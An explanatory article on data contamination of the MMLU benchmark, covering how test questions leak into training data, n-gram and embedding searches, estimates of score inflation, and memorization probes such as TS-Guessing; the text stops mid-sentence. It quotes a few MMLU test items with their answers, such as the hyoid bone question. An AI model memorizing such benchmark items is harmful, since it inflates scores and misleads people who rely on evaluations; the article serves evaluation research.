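# Data contamination of MMLU and the contamination-free benchmark MMLU-CF

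## What it means for MMLU to be contaminated

Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) is a multiple-choice exam for language models that covers 57 subjects. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020) introduced it to measure how much models learn from their training text, and MMLU scores became one of the standard results developers report when they release a model. The questions and answers have been on the public internet since 2020. Because models train largely on internet text, a model may have trained on the same exam that later tests it, a problem researchers call data contamination.

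A contaminated benchmark can make a model look better than it is. It is hard to tell whether this has happened with MMLU, and by how much, partly because people use "contaminated" for three separate claims: that a question was in the training data, that a model remembers the question, and that remembering it raised the model's score. Researchers at Microsoft tried to avoid the problem by building a replacement benchmark, *MMLU-CF* (2024).

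### The exam

One question in the anatomy section reads: "What is the embryological origin of the hyoid bone?" The hyoid is a small bone in the neck. The four options are pharyngeal arches, ridges of tissue in the early embryo: (A) the first, (B) the first and second, (C) the second, (D) the second and third. The correct answer is D.

Hendrycks and colleagues built MMLU from 15,908 questions, which students gathered by hand from free online sources. These included practice questions for the US medical licensing exam and questions written for undergraduate courses. The subjects range from elementary mathematics to professional law. The test set has 14,079 questions, with at least 100 per subject, and the rest are for tuning settings or serve as worked examples.

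An MMLU prompt ends with the word "Answer:", the model assigns a probability to each of the letters A, B, C and D, and the most probable letter counts as its answer. Accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right, so blind guessing gives about 25%. In a "5-shot" test, the prompt includes five solved questions from the same subject before the one being scored. These examples show the model the format without changing its parameters. A "zero-shot" test omits them. In 2020 the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% in the 5-shot test, compared with 34.5% for crowd workers without special training and an estimated 89.8% for experts.

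MMLU came without a large set of practice questions drawn from the same pool as its test questions. Hendrycks and colleagues assumed that models would already have the necessary knowledge from training on internet text. A model is therefore supposed to prepare by training on text about subjects such as anatomy, not on the test questions themselves.

### How the questions reach the training data

According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), a dataset can end up in a web crawl because its makers built it from text that was already online or because someone uploaded it afterwards. Both apply to MMLU. Its files are on GitHub and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and a crawler that collects them gets the questions, options and answer key together. The web pages the questions came from are older than MMLU, so a model could have trained on them before the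 benchmark existed. Hendrycks and colleagues noted that most of these sources were PDFs or websites that kept questions and answers on separate pages.

Such text is rare as a share of a training corpus. *FLUX* (2026), a project on preparing training data, searched about 62 million documents for text from nine benchmarks. It found MMLU material in 117 documents, more than for any other benchmark, and removed that material. That is about two documents per million, but a large model trains on hundreds of times as much text, and a single page is enough to leak a question.

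Copies and study guides put MMLU questions in more places online. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, ran web searches for 513 MMLU questions, nine from each subject. They flagged a question if more than 30% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the top search results along with the correct answer, and 13.8% of the sample met that rule. This measures what is on the web, which is only a rough guide to what any developer trained on. Searches for the English wording also miss translated copies.

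Leaks also happen after the main training run, when developers fine-tune a model on a smaller, selected set of examples. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, word for word in a fine-tuning dataset for the open model Olmo 3. The Olmo team had screened its data for benchmark questions, and has since fixed the error. Fine-tuning examples written by other models carry a similar risk. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found rewordings of 12.8% of the coding test HumanEval in a dataset generated by GPT-3.5. Neither case involves MMLU, but its questions could leak in the same ways.

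Finally, a developer can deliberately add test questions to the training data to climb a leaderboard, which Reddy and Karmakar list as a separate route to contamination. An outsider would struggle to tell a moderate amount of this from carelessness, but a large amount would be obvious. When Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, deliberately trained Meta's Llama 3 8B on the English test set, its MMLU score rose from 63.8% to 98.0%.

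### Contamination, memory and inflation

Yao and colleagues point out that there is no agreed definition of contamination. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) sorts the competing definitions by whether answers leaked, whether reworded questions count, and whether the unit is a single question or a whole dataset. Some definitions count a leak as contamination only if it inflates scores. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025), for example, defines contamination as overlap between training and test data "such that test results overestimate" what the model can do on new questions. Under this definition, one can no longer ask how much harm contamination did, because a harmless leak would not count as contamination.

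It is cleaner to keep three things apart:

- **Contamination** is the presence of test questions, or close equivalents, in a model's training data. It is a fact about the data.
- **Memory** is what the finished model retains of those questions, for example the ability to complete one word for word. It is a fact about the model.
- **Inflation** is the part of a test score that is due to contamination: the model's score minus the score it would have had if the questions had been absent from its training.

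Inflation usually has to be estimated, because nobody trains a large model again without the leaked questions to measure the difference. If a share *c* of the questions leaked, and the leak raised accuracy on those questions by *g*, then inflation is *c* × *g*, provided that the leak did nothing for the other questions. Reddy and Karmakar used this kind of estimate to put the inflation of MMLU scores at about 4.0 points. They multiplied the 13.8% of questions that were flagged by a typical accuracy of 74% and by a fixed factor of 0.4, which assumes that a leak adds about 30 points on each affected question. Their *c* comes from a web search and their *g* from a formula, and the calculation doesn't use any comparison of a model's answers on leaked and clean questions.

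Experiments that deliberately leak test questions into training data show why the assumption matters. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted questions from seven benchmarks, about a fifth of them from MMLU, into the training data of small models. They measured training length against the "Chinchilla" rule of thumb, roughly 20 tokens (word fragments) of training text per model parameter. A 774-million-parameter model trained for one Chinchilla length, with each leaked question appearing four times, scored 64.8% on the leaked questions and 49.2% on comparable questions that were not leaked. But when a 124-million-parameter model was trained on the questions early and then on clean text for another five Chinchilla lengths, the advantage disappeared, even for questions that had appeared 144 times, so the model was contaminated but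 its score was not inflated. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports a similar experiment, in which the effect again grew with repetition and could fade with further training. Many recent models train far beyond the Chinchilla length, so an early leak may have little lasting effect. A leak during fine-tuning is followed by much less training that could erase its effect.

A model can also memorize test data with little or no gain in its test score. In *Data Contamination*, Magar and Schwartz (2022) trained BERT, an older language model, on Wikipedia mixed with 100 copies of labelled test sentences from a sentiment benchmark. They defined memorization as how much better the model filled in the hidden labels of sentences it had seen than of sentences it hadn't, and exploitation as how much better it classified the seen sentences after fine-tuning. In one setting, memorization was 15% and exploitation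 was below 1%. A model also gains nothing from remembering the hyoid bone question if it would have picked D anyway because it was trained on anatomy textbooks.

Contamination can also raise a model's score without showing up in tests for memorized text. Yao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on a Spanish translation of MMLU, and its score on the English original rose from 63.8% to 80.6%, but it became worse at reproducing the English answer options. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (Abbas, Shammaa and Awad, 2026) reports a similar result with Arabic: a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model went from 57.7% to 69.0%, while English-language memory probes mostly found nothing. The models had plainly retained something, but not in the wording the probes tested for. A negative result from such a probe is therefore weak evidence that a score is clean.

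### What counts as the same question

Dodge and colleagues distinguish two kinds of contamination. In input-and-label contamination, the training data contains both the question and its correct answer, and they consider a test set unfit for use if this has happened. In input-only contamination, the training data contains the question without the answer. This is milder, but they warn that it can still make few-shot and zero-shot results misleading, and those are the settings in which people use MMLU. A copy of the MMLU files in the training data is input-and-label contamination, while an old practice exam with its answer key in a separate PDF may be input-only.

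The other distinction is between an exact copy and a semantic duplicate, a training text with the same content as a test question in different words. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. This criterion works well for the programming problems and puzzles they studied, but it takes more care to apply to MMLU's many questions of plain fact, such as the hyoid question.

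A textbook page that teaches a fact tested by MMLU should not count as contamination, because the exam exists to measure what models learn from such pages. For example, a page stating that the hyoid develops from the second and third pharyngeal arches is enough to answer the question about the hyoid's origin. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) proposes a definition that would count this page as contamination, since it covers any "semantically neighboring information sufficient to point toward the correct answer". Under that definition, a model could avoid contamination only by not learning the subject. Hendrycks and colleagues checked GPT-3 only for memory of their exact questions, and treated the related text it had seen on Wikipedia as a separate matter. There is also some experimental support for a narrow definition. When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned a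 model on texts that resembled items from a reasoning benchmark without duplicating them, its score barely changed. That result concerns reasoning puzzles, however, and a page that states a fact surely does help a model answer a question about it.

A practice exam that asks "From which pharyngeal arches does the hyoid bone arise?" and gives the answer is instead a semantic duplicate, and it counts as contamination even if its author had never heard of MMLU. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B on reworded MMLU questions, passing over them 16 times, and its score rose from 54.8% to 85.9%. The usual search for shared runs of words did not detect the reworded copies. An accidental leak would give a model far less exposure than 16 passes over the entire exam, so the 31-point rise shows how much rewordings can raise a score but is weak evidence of how much they typically do.

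A web page may contain the question but not the four options. If it also lacks the answer, this is a partial case of input-only contamination. If it explains that the answer is the second and third arches, it reveals everything except the letter D and the distractors (the wrong options), so it seems right to treat this as input-and-label contamination. Researchers have different rules for counting such pages, and this alone can make two contamination rates for MMLU differ. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), a study of public training corpora, counted a test item only if all its input fields appeared in one document, so the page would not qualify if the options are among those fields. Reddy and Karmakar required the question's wording and the correct answer but no distractors, so the page could qualify under their rule.

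### Practice on the same kind of test

A model can also get better at MMLU by training on other multiple-choice questions, without seeing any from MMLU. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this "training on the test task" and do not consider it malpractice. It falls outside the definition of contamination because no test question has leaked. It still raises scores, so it is easy to mistake for inflation.

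To see how much it matters, they compared 56 models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, divided into those trained before and after November 2023. Around that time developers began to describe mixing question-and-answer material into their main training data. Bigger training runs give better scores, so the comparison had to correct for the computing power each model had used:

*A* = *α* · max(0, log *C* − *c*ₑ) + *θN* + *r* + *ε*

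Here *A* is accuracy, *C* is the computing power used in training, *c*ₑ is the point at which models start to beat guessing, *α* is how fast accuracy rises after that, *r* is the accuracy of guessing and *ε* is noise. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. So *θ* is the average lead of newer models over older ones at equal computing power, which was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU.

They then trained every model on the same set of about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, going through the set three times. The older models improved a lot and the newer ones only a little. The newer models' lead shrank to 0.5 points and was no longer statistically significant.

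Leaked answers don't easily explain this, because the practice questions came from other exams and could not have taught the older models the MMLU answers that the newer ones had supposedly memorized. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also varied the test format. In a "cloze" test, the model sees the question without a list of options, and its answer is the option whose text it rates as the most likely continuation. They ran both formats on MMLU, ARC Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense).

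| Lead of newer models, in percentage points | Cloze format | Options listed | Options listed, after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The MMLU cloze result is not decisive by itself, because a model that had memorized "the answer is D" would also lose its advantage without the answer letters. The ARC and HellaSwag results are more informative because both benchmarks normally use the cloze format, and newer models had no real lead on them until the researchers listed the options. Familiarity with multiple-choice questions explains this pattern much better than memorization of particular answers.

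The experiment measures a difference between two groups of models. Almost all of the 56 models came out after MMLU was public, and if leaked questions had raised the scores of old and new models by the same amount, *θ* would not reflect the increase. An average over dozens of models also would not reveal one developer who had trained on the test.

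## Searching the training data for MMLU questions

The most direct way to find out whether a model trained on MMLU is to look for the questions in its training data. Developers usually search for n-gram overlap, counting a question as leaked if it shares a run of *n* consecutive words with a training document. To estimate how much the leaks inflate the model's score, they compare its accuracy on the flagged questions with its accuracy on the rest.

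### How n-gram overlap works

To search for the hyoid question, a program first removes the punctuation and converts the text to lowercase, which leaves nine words: "what is the embryological origin of the hyoid bone". It then lists every run of *n* consecutive words. A text of *m* words has *m* − *n* + 1 of these, so for *n* = 8 there are two, one ending in "hyoid" and the other in "bone". If either run appears anywhere in the training data, the program flags the question.

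With *n* = 13, a common choice, the question is too short to contain a 13-word run, so the program can't flag it however many copies leaked. Adding the correct answer, option D ("the second and third pharyngeal arches"), brings the text to 15 words, which contain three runs. But if a page prints options A, B and C between the question and option D, none of those runs will appear, and the search will miss a complete copy of the item.

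Short runs, by contrast, can produce false matches. "Which of the following is the most likely diagnosis" has nine words and is a stock ending for medical exam questions. A rule that looks for eight-word matches would flag any question with this ending if the training data contained an unrelated case that ended the same way. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) describes one remedy, called Longest-Match, which scores a question by the share of its tokens that fall in the longest single matching stretch. Scattered stock phrases therefore don't add up to a high score.

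### Comparing flagged and clean questions

Suppose a search flags 11% of the questions, and the model gets 76% of those right and 68% of the others. Its total score is 0.11 × 76 + 0.89 × 68 = 68.88%. If the flagged questions are otherwise as hard as the rest, the model would have scored 68% without the leak, so the leak raised its score by about 0.9 points.

The estimate of 0.9 points of inflation assumes that the flagged questions are as hard as the rest. If they are easier, some of the 8-point gap has nothing to do with the leak, and inflation is below 0.9 points. If they are harder, inflation is above 0.9 points. For example, if the model would have got only 60% of them right without the leak, the leak raised its accuracy on them by 16 points, and inflation is about 1.8 points. The flagged questions could be easier because a question that many websites copied may concern a famous fact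 that models learn anyway. They could be harder because a long question has more runs of words that could match the training data, and it may also be harder to answer.

OpenAI compared GPT-4's scores on flagged and unflagged exam questions, and the model sometimes did worse on the flagged ones. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the search flagged 35% of 40 questions from the quantitative section of the GRE, a US admissions test for graduate school. GPT-4 got 71.4% of the flagged questions right (10 of 14) and 88.5% of the others (23 of 26). Training on a question presumably doesn't make a model worse at it, so the flagged questions were probably harder, or the difference was due to chance.

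The comparison also underestimates inflation if the search misses leaked questions and counts them as clean. Suppose that in the example above another 11% of the questions leaked in different words, the search missed them, and the model got 76% of those right too. Its accuracy on the questions that really were new to it is then 66.9%, and inflation is 2.0 points instead of 0.9.

### What developers have reported

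The GPT-3 contamination study doesn't cover MMLU, which was published later in 2020, but its method became a model for later studies. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, reported that contamination had a minimal effect on most datasets. For the few where it might have inflated the results, they either withheld the score or marked it with an asterisk. They looked for matching runs of 8 to 13 words, according to Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*, and flagged over 90% of the items in three reading-comprehension tests. Flagging so many items leaves few clean questions for comparison, and those few may be unusual.

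For GPT-4, OpenAI looked for shared strings of 50 characters, about the length of the whole hyoid question. It estimated that about 0.6% of MMLU was contaminated and reported a score of 86.4%, with no separate score for the clean questions. The missing score hardly matters, because the leaked questions could have raised GPT-4's score by at most about 0.6 points, provided the search found all the leaks. Li and colleagues object that OpenAI searched only the pre-training data and left out later fine-tuning. That is a fair criticism of the exam results, but OpenAI ran the MMLU test on the base model, before fine-tuning with human feedback.

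Meta's figures for Llama 2 are much higher. Meta matched individual tokens instead of whole questions and tolerated small differences in wording. According to Li and colleagues' summary of the results, more than 16% of MMLU questions were contaminated to some degree, and about 11% seriously, meaning that over 80% of their tokens matched. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, scored 9.8 points higher on contaminated humanities questions than on the others. Across all of MMLU, the gap was only 2.0 points. Multiplying that gap by the 11% share suggests that contamination inflated the model's overall score by about 0.2 points. The humanities gap is hard to interpret because some of MMLU's history questions quote long passages from historical documents, so a match may come from the document instead of a leaked question.

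More recent reports tend to describe how developers filtered test questions out of the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues collected these descriptions:

- Anthropic used exact matches, shared substrings and 20-grams for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.
- DeepSeek used 10-grams for its R1 model.
- The Olmo team used 13-grams for Olmo 3.
- Google mentioned a semantic check for Gemini 2.5, alongside n-grams, but gave no details of how it worked.

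They found that newer releases either omit the subject or refer readers to older documents. A filter is useful, but readers can't tell from its description how many questions got through or how those questions affected the score.

### Searches by outsiders

Outsiders can rarely search the training data of a commercial model. They can instead test the model itself, for example with TS-Guessing, which hides part of a test item and prompts the model to fill it in, or they can search data that resembles the training data. Li and colleagues searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that makes up a large part of many training sets.

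The researchers filled in the blank in each MMLU question with the correct answer, or put the answer after the question if there was no blank, and searched for the result with Bing. They checked whether Common Crawl had indexed the address of each page Bing returned. Then they scored the overlap with METEOR, a measure from machine translation that tolerates inserted words and different word endings. They counted a question as contaminated if its METEOR recall (roughly, the share of its words that the page contained) was above 0.75. The matching words had to lie within a stretch of text at most twice as long as the query, and the score fell if they came in a different order.

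This search flagged 29.1% of MMLU's test questions on pages from October 2020 to October 2023. The matching page had both the question and the answer for 24.3% of all questions (input-and-label contamination) and only the question for 4.8% (input-only contamination). For Llama 2, the researchers searched only pages from 2017 to 2020 because they assumed that its web data ended in 2020, although Meta's model card gives a cutoff of September 2022. They flagged 9.7% of the questions, close to Meta's own figure of 11%, but may have missed later copies. MMLU came out in 2020, so most of those earlier matches are probably the practice exams that its questions came from.

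| Source of the figure | Text searched | Rule for flagging a question | Share of MMLU flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GPT-4 Technical Report* | GPT-4's pre-training data | Shares a 50-character string | About 0.6% |
| Meta, on Llama 2 | Llama 2's training data | Over 80% of tokens match | About 11% |
| Li and colleagues | Web pages, 2017–2020 | METEOR recall above 0.75 | 9.7% |
| Li and colleagues | Web pages, 2020–2023 | METEOR recall above 0.75 | 29.1% |
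| Reddy and Karmakar | Web search results, 2026 | Over 30% of eight-word runs, plus the answer | 13.8% |

OpenAI's figure is much lower than the others. Its matching rule doesn't explain the gap, because a shared string of 50 characters is, if anything, easier to meet than Meta's threshold of 80% of tokens. OpenAI may have removed MMLU from the data beforehand, or its search may have missed copies.

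Li and colleagues also tested whether keeping the source pages out of the training data would prevent contamination. The first release of MMLU came with a list of web addresses for developers to block. Blocking those addresses would have prevented only 1.5% of the contamination that Li and colleagues found. Blocking the entire websites would have prevented 21%, because the questions had also spread to other sites.

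Li and colleagues ran 15 models on the clean and contaminated questions and found that contamination had little detectable effect on scores. Nine models did better on questions that had leaked with their answers than on clean ones, six did worse, and the average lead was 0.2 points. Llama 2 70B had the largest lead, 2.75 points. If 9.7% of the questions had leaked to it, that lead would inflate its overall score by about 0.3 points, which is close to the figure from Meta's data. Both figures are far below the 4.0 points that Reddy and Karmakar estimated by assuming a gain of about 30 points on each leaked question. A preprint of the same report (Li, Guerin and Lin, 2023) also supports the humanities result, with a lead of 8.5 points for Llama 2 70B in those subjects.

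These numbers are reliable only if leaked and clean questions are equally hard, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that they aren't. All 15 models did worse on questions that had leaked without an answer than on clean questions, 14 of them by 9 to 15 points. Li and colleagues suggest that nobody had posted solutions because these questions were harder. By the same reasoning, questions with posted answers may be a little easier than average, in which case even the small leads overstate the effect of the leak.

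Models may do better on leaked questions simply because those questions are easier. Testing models that are unlikely to have benefited from the leak helps to check this. Li and colleagues did something close to this with C-Eval, a Chinese exam similar to MMLU. Yi 6B, which was trained on both Chinese and English, scored 14 points higher on the leaked questions than on the clean ones. Of two models trained mainly on English, Llama 2 7B scored 2.3 points higher on the leaked questions and Mistral 7B scored 1.1 points lower. If the leaked questions were merely easier, all three models should have done better on them. The control isn't perfect, because Llama 2 scored not far above guessing, so a difference in difficulty would hardly change its score. But the result is better evidence of inflation than a gap in a single model. It also shows that the method can detect a large effect, which makes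 the small effect on MMLU more believable.

Li and colleagues also tried Min-K%, which infers whether a model has seen a text from the probabilities the model assigns to its words. This method put the gap on MMLU at 11.5 points, while Meta found a gap of 2.0 by searching the training data. The Min-K% figure is probably higher because the method selects questions whose text the model predicts well, and models tend to do well on those whether or not they leaked.

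### What string matching misses

These searches all depend on shared wording. A leaked question such as "From which pharyngeal arches does the hyoid bone arise?" shares only three consecutive words with the MMLU version, "the hyoid bone", so no sensible n-gram rule would catch it. Yet training on reworded questions can still raise scores. Llama 2 13B reached 85.9% after Yang and colleagues trained it on reworded MMLU questions, half a point below the 86.4% that OpenAI reported for GPT-4.

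That experiment used deliberate rewordings. Spiesberger and colleagues also searched the public training data of Olmo 3 to find out how often semantic duplicates occur by accident. They took all of the fine-tuning data and a random 1% of the pre-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text, and used a language model to convert each passage and test item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then picked out passages whose embeddings were very close to a test item's and had Google's Gemini models judge whether each pair was a duplicate.

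They searched for problems from two programming tests, MBPP and CodeForces, rather than MMLU, and found at least one semantic duplicate for all MBPP problems and 76% of CodeForces problems. On pairs that the researchers had labelled by hand, the first Gemini judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates. With 100 candidates per problem in each of five datasets, that error rate alone would give nearly every problem a false duplicate, so the result depends heavily on a second check by a stronger model. The definition of a semantic duplicate is also broad. In 43% of the MBPP pairs they classified and 63% of the CodeForces pairs, the two problems were different but had the same algorithm as their solution. One MBPP task is to compute the volume of a sphere, and its "duplicate" is a short function that does this in another programming language. This is similar to the textbook page that states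 where the hyoid comes from, which should not count as contamination.

The result about filters is more robust. Spiesberger and colleagues ran published decontamination methods on the duplicate pairs they had confirmed. GPT-3's 13-gram rule removed 6.1% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.1% of the MBPP pairs, and GPT-4's 50-character rule did about as well. All the methods together removed 10.9% and 0.6%. The Olmo team had already filtered its data, so the duplicates that are easiest to detect may have been missing from the sample, but this is unlikely to explain such low rates.

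To measure how duplicates affect scores, the researchers then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on duplicates of half of a benchmark's items and tested it on the original wording of both halves. The benchmark MuSR consists of reasoning problems, such as murder mysteries told as long stories.

| Benchmark | Duplicates used | Accuracy before | After, half trained on | After, other half |
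|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning) | Exact | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% |
| MuSR | Semantic (story rewritten) | 66.0% | 85.8% | 86.2% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | Exact | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% |
| ZebraLogic | Semantic (paraphrased) | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% |
| MBPP (programming) | Exact | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% |
| MBPP | Semantic | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% |

In a second experiment, they mixed four semantic duplicates of each of 125 MuSR items into 10,000 fine-tuning examples, a proportion meant to be realistic. After ten passes, three models scored 13 to 17 points higher on those items than they did after training without duplicates, and 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of the benchmark. The proportion was less realistic than intended, because it was based on the duplicate rate they had estimated for MBPP, and they had found no natural duplicates of MuSR.

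In the MuSR rows of the table, the model gained about 20 points from the duplicates, equally on the items it had trained on and the items it hadn't. A developer who compared the flagged items with the clean ones would have wrongly concluded that the score wasn't inflated.

MMLU is probably less exposed to this problem. MuSR's stories all come from a few templates, so practice on one helps with the others, whereas knowing the origin of the hyoid bone doesn't help answer a question about contract law. Leaked MMLU questions could still raise scores on the other questions by making a model familiar with the format or by teaching it facts that several questions in a subject share. The estimates of 0.2 and 0.3 points for Llama 2 would not include such gains.

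## Testing whether a model remembers MMLU questions

*Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2024) found that developers had not disclosed the training data for any of the ten leading models it checked in October 2024. Researchers therefore test models directly, often by showing a model part of a benchmark question and asking for the rest. If the model can supply it, it may remember the question from training, but this doesn't show that the memory raised its score.

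### The check in the original MMLU paper

When Hendrycks and colleagues released MMLU, they checked whether GPT-3 had memorized its questions. They reasoned that GPT-3 should assign an unusually high probability to the text of a memorized question and also answer it correctly. If memorization had driven the scores, accuracy should have been higher in subjects whose questions, without the answers, had a higher average log probability. Across the 57 subjects, accuracy tended to be lower when the log probability was higher, with a correlation of −0.43 in the zero-shot test and −0.56 in the few-shot test. They took this as a sign that GPT-3 had not memorized the exact questions.

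The check could only have detected widespread memorization. Each data point is an average over a whole subject, so a few memorized questions would barely move it. Subjects also differ in how predictable their wording is. For example, nearly every question in Moral Scenarios opens with the same long sentence, so a few examples in the prompt make the next question easy to predict, but GPT-3 did badly on that subject. GPT-3 also came out before MMLU, so it could have seen the sources of the questions but not the finished benchmark.

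### Asking a model to finish a question

Guided instruction is a more direct test of whether a model remembers a text. In *Time Travel in LLMs*, Golchin and Surdeanu (2023) gave models the start of a dataset item with two prompts. In the guided prompt, they named the dataset and the split (training, validation or test) and asked the model to finish the item exactly as it appears there. In the general prompt, they asked for a suitable ending without naming the dataset. One item in WNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, begins with a dog chasing a cat up a tree. Under the guided prompt, GPT-4 gave the second sentence word for word: "The cat waited at the top." Under the general prompt, it wrote a longer sentence with a similar meaning.

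Golchin and Surdeanu took ten random items from each split and tried two rules for deciding whether the split had leaked:

- **Comparing the prompts.** A split counts as leaked if the guided completions resemble the real endings significantly more than the general completions do. The researchers measured resemblance with ROUGE-L, which scores shared words in the same order, and BLEURT, which estimates similarity of meaning.
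- **Counting matches.** GPT-4 compares the guided completions with the real endings. One exact match or two near-exact matches in ten are enough to flag the split.

Counting matches worked better, agreeing with two human experts on all 14 splits of seven datasets when the tested model was GPT-4, and on 13 when it was GPT-3.5. However, the experts judged the same completions by the same rule, so the agreement shows only that GPT-4 can recognize a near-copy about as well as a person can. Nobody compared the verdicts with the models' training data. For GPT-3.5, the experts flagged one split as contaminated and the method flagged none, so a method that never flagged anything would also have agreed with them on 13 of the 14 splits.

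Golchin and Surdeanu got better evidence by leaking data deliberately. They trained GPT-3.5 further on items from three datasets that had shown no sign of contamination, and it then reproduced at least one item from each dataset exactly. But the added training text included the names of the dataset and the split, which the guided prompt also provides. The test might therefore miss a model that remembers an MMLU question from a study site that didn't name the dataset.

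None of the seven datasets was MMLU. *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models* (Samuel, Zhou and Zou, 2024) later tried guided instruction on ten MMLU test questions. GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 70B and Llama 2 70B produced no exact or near-exact matches. But ten questions is a very small sample. If a model could recite 10% of MMLU's questions, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

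A model may also recognize a text it can't recite. Golchin and Surdeanu (2023) tested for this in *Data Contamination Quiz* with five-option questions. One option is an original dataset item, three are copies in which GPT-4 has replaced some words with synonyms, and the last is "none of the provided options". Because models favor certain positions, they first ran the quiz with only reworded copies, then put the originals in positions the model had rarely chosen. With items from AG News, a dataset of news articles, GPT-4 never chose option B in the first round. When option B was the original, GPT-4 chose it 88 times out of 100.

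The quiz did well at detecting items deliberately leaked to GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The models picked the original version 70 to 87 times when all 100 quiz items had leaked, 47 to 49 times when half had, and 2 to 5 times when none had. Guided instruction detected at most 1% of the items in any of these tests.

The quiz is harder to interpret on MMLU. Samuel and colleagues used a version with four options, so a model that guessed would pick the original 25% of the time. GPT-4 picked it 68% of the time, Llama 3 47% and Claude 3 29%. GPT-4 may have remembered many of the questions, but Samuel and colleagues warn that text with swapped synonyms often reads unnaturally, which can make the original easy to identify. For example, someone who had studied anatomy but never seen MMLU would still prefer "the embryological origin of the hyoid bone" to "the embryological source of the hyoid bone".

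### Guessing a hidden answer option

*Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) introduced TS-Guessing, the source of the best-known evidence that models remember MMLU. One version hides a key word in the question. The version used on MMLU gives the model the question, the correct answer and two of the wrong answers, and asks it to supply the third wrong answer. Knowing the subject helps a model find the correct answer, but the question's writer chose how to word the wrong ones, so an exact match suggests that the model remembers the question. For example, one MMLU question asks which option is not a nonstate actor that threatens the United States, and the answer is D, China. With option C hidden, ChatGPT filled in "Drug traffickers", exactly as in the test.

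Some distractors are easy to guess, so Deng and colleagues removed questions with yes/no or true/false options, mathematical symbols or other very simple options, and questions in which any two options had a ROUGE-L score above 0.65. This would remove the hyoid question, because option B ("the first and second pharyngeal arches") and option D ("the second and third pharyngeal arches") share four of their six words in the same order, a score of 0.67. Anyone who saw three of that question's options could probably guess the fourth.

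On the remaining MMLU questions, the exact match rate was 57% for GPT-4, 52% for ChatGPT, 1% for Mistral 7B and 0% for Llama 2 13B. On five other benchmarks, neither OpenAI model scored above 12%. When Deng and colleagues fine-tuned ChatGPT on the MMLU test set, its rate rose to nearly 100%.

These figures are good evidence of memory only if models can usually supply the hidden distractor when they have trained on the question and usually can't when they haven't. The fine-tuning result shows that a heavy, recent leak makes the distractors easy to recall, but a model might not recall those of a question that appeared once in a huge pre-training corpus. Fu and colleagues cite several studies in which models could recite a text only after seeing it repeatedly.

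A low score doesn't show that a model is uncontaminated. Llama 2 13B scored 0%, although Meta had found MMLU contamination in Llama 2's training data. Deng and colleagues also tried several other open models, and most gave the correct answer instead of the hidden distractor, however the instructions were phrased. Such models may score low only because they didn't follow the instructions.

A capable model can probably also guess a distractor it has never seen. Deng and colleagues argue against this because the list of possible wrong options is large, perhaps infinite. They add that GPT-4 did little better than ChatGPT, which suggests that the probe doesn't depend much on reasoning ability. But exam writers don't choose distractors at random from that list. Drug traffickers are among the first nonstate threats most people would name, and ChatGPT could see two other distractors that showed what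 kind of answer belonged there. GPT-4 and ChatGPT may have scored alike because both are good enough to make such guesses. The low rates on other benchmarks may be partly due to their format, since the options in HellaSwag are long continuations that nobody could guess word for word, while many MMLU options have only a few words.

The way to settle this is to run the same probe on new questions, written after the model's training ended, with similar subjects and equally long options. Suppose the model guesses the hidden distractor in a share *b* of the new questions. If it remembers a share *m* of the old questions, always completes those correctly and guesses the rest at the same rate *b*, then its exact match rate *e* on the old questions is

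*e* = *m* + (1 − *m*)*b*, which gives *m* = (*e* − *b*) / (1 − *b*).

For GPT-4, *e* is 57%. If *b* is zero, GPT-4 remembers 57% of the questions, but that share falls to 39% if *b* is 30% and to 14% if *b* is 50%. Deng and colleagues did not report a value for *b*.

### Later results with TS-Guessing

Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, ran something close to this control. They had AI models write new multiple-choice questions from textbooks on machine learning and finance. They tried TS-Guessing on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, using only questions whose options were numbers, mathematical expressions or phrases of at most five words. For comparison, they used three existing benchmarks, including the machine-learning questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten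 options per question.

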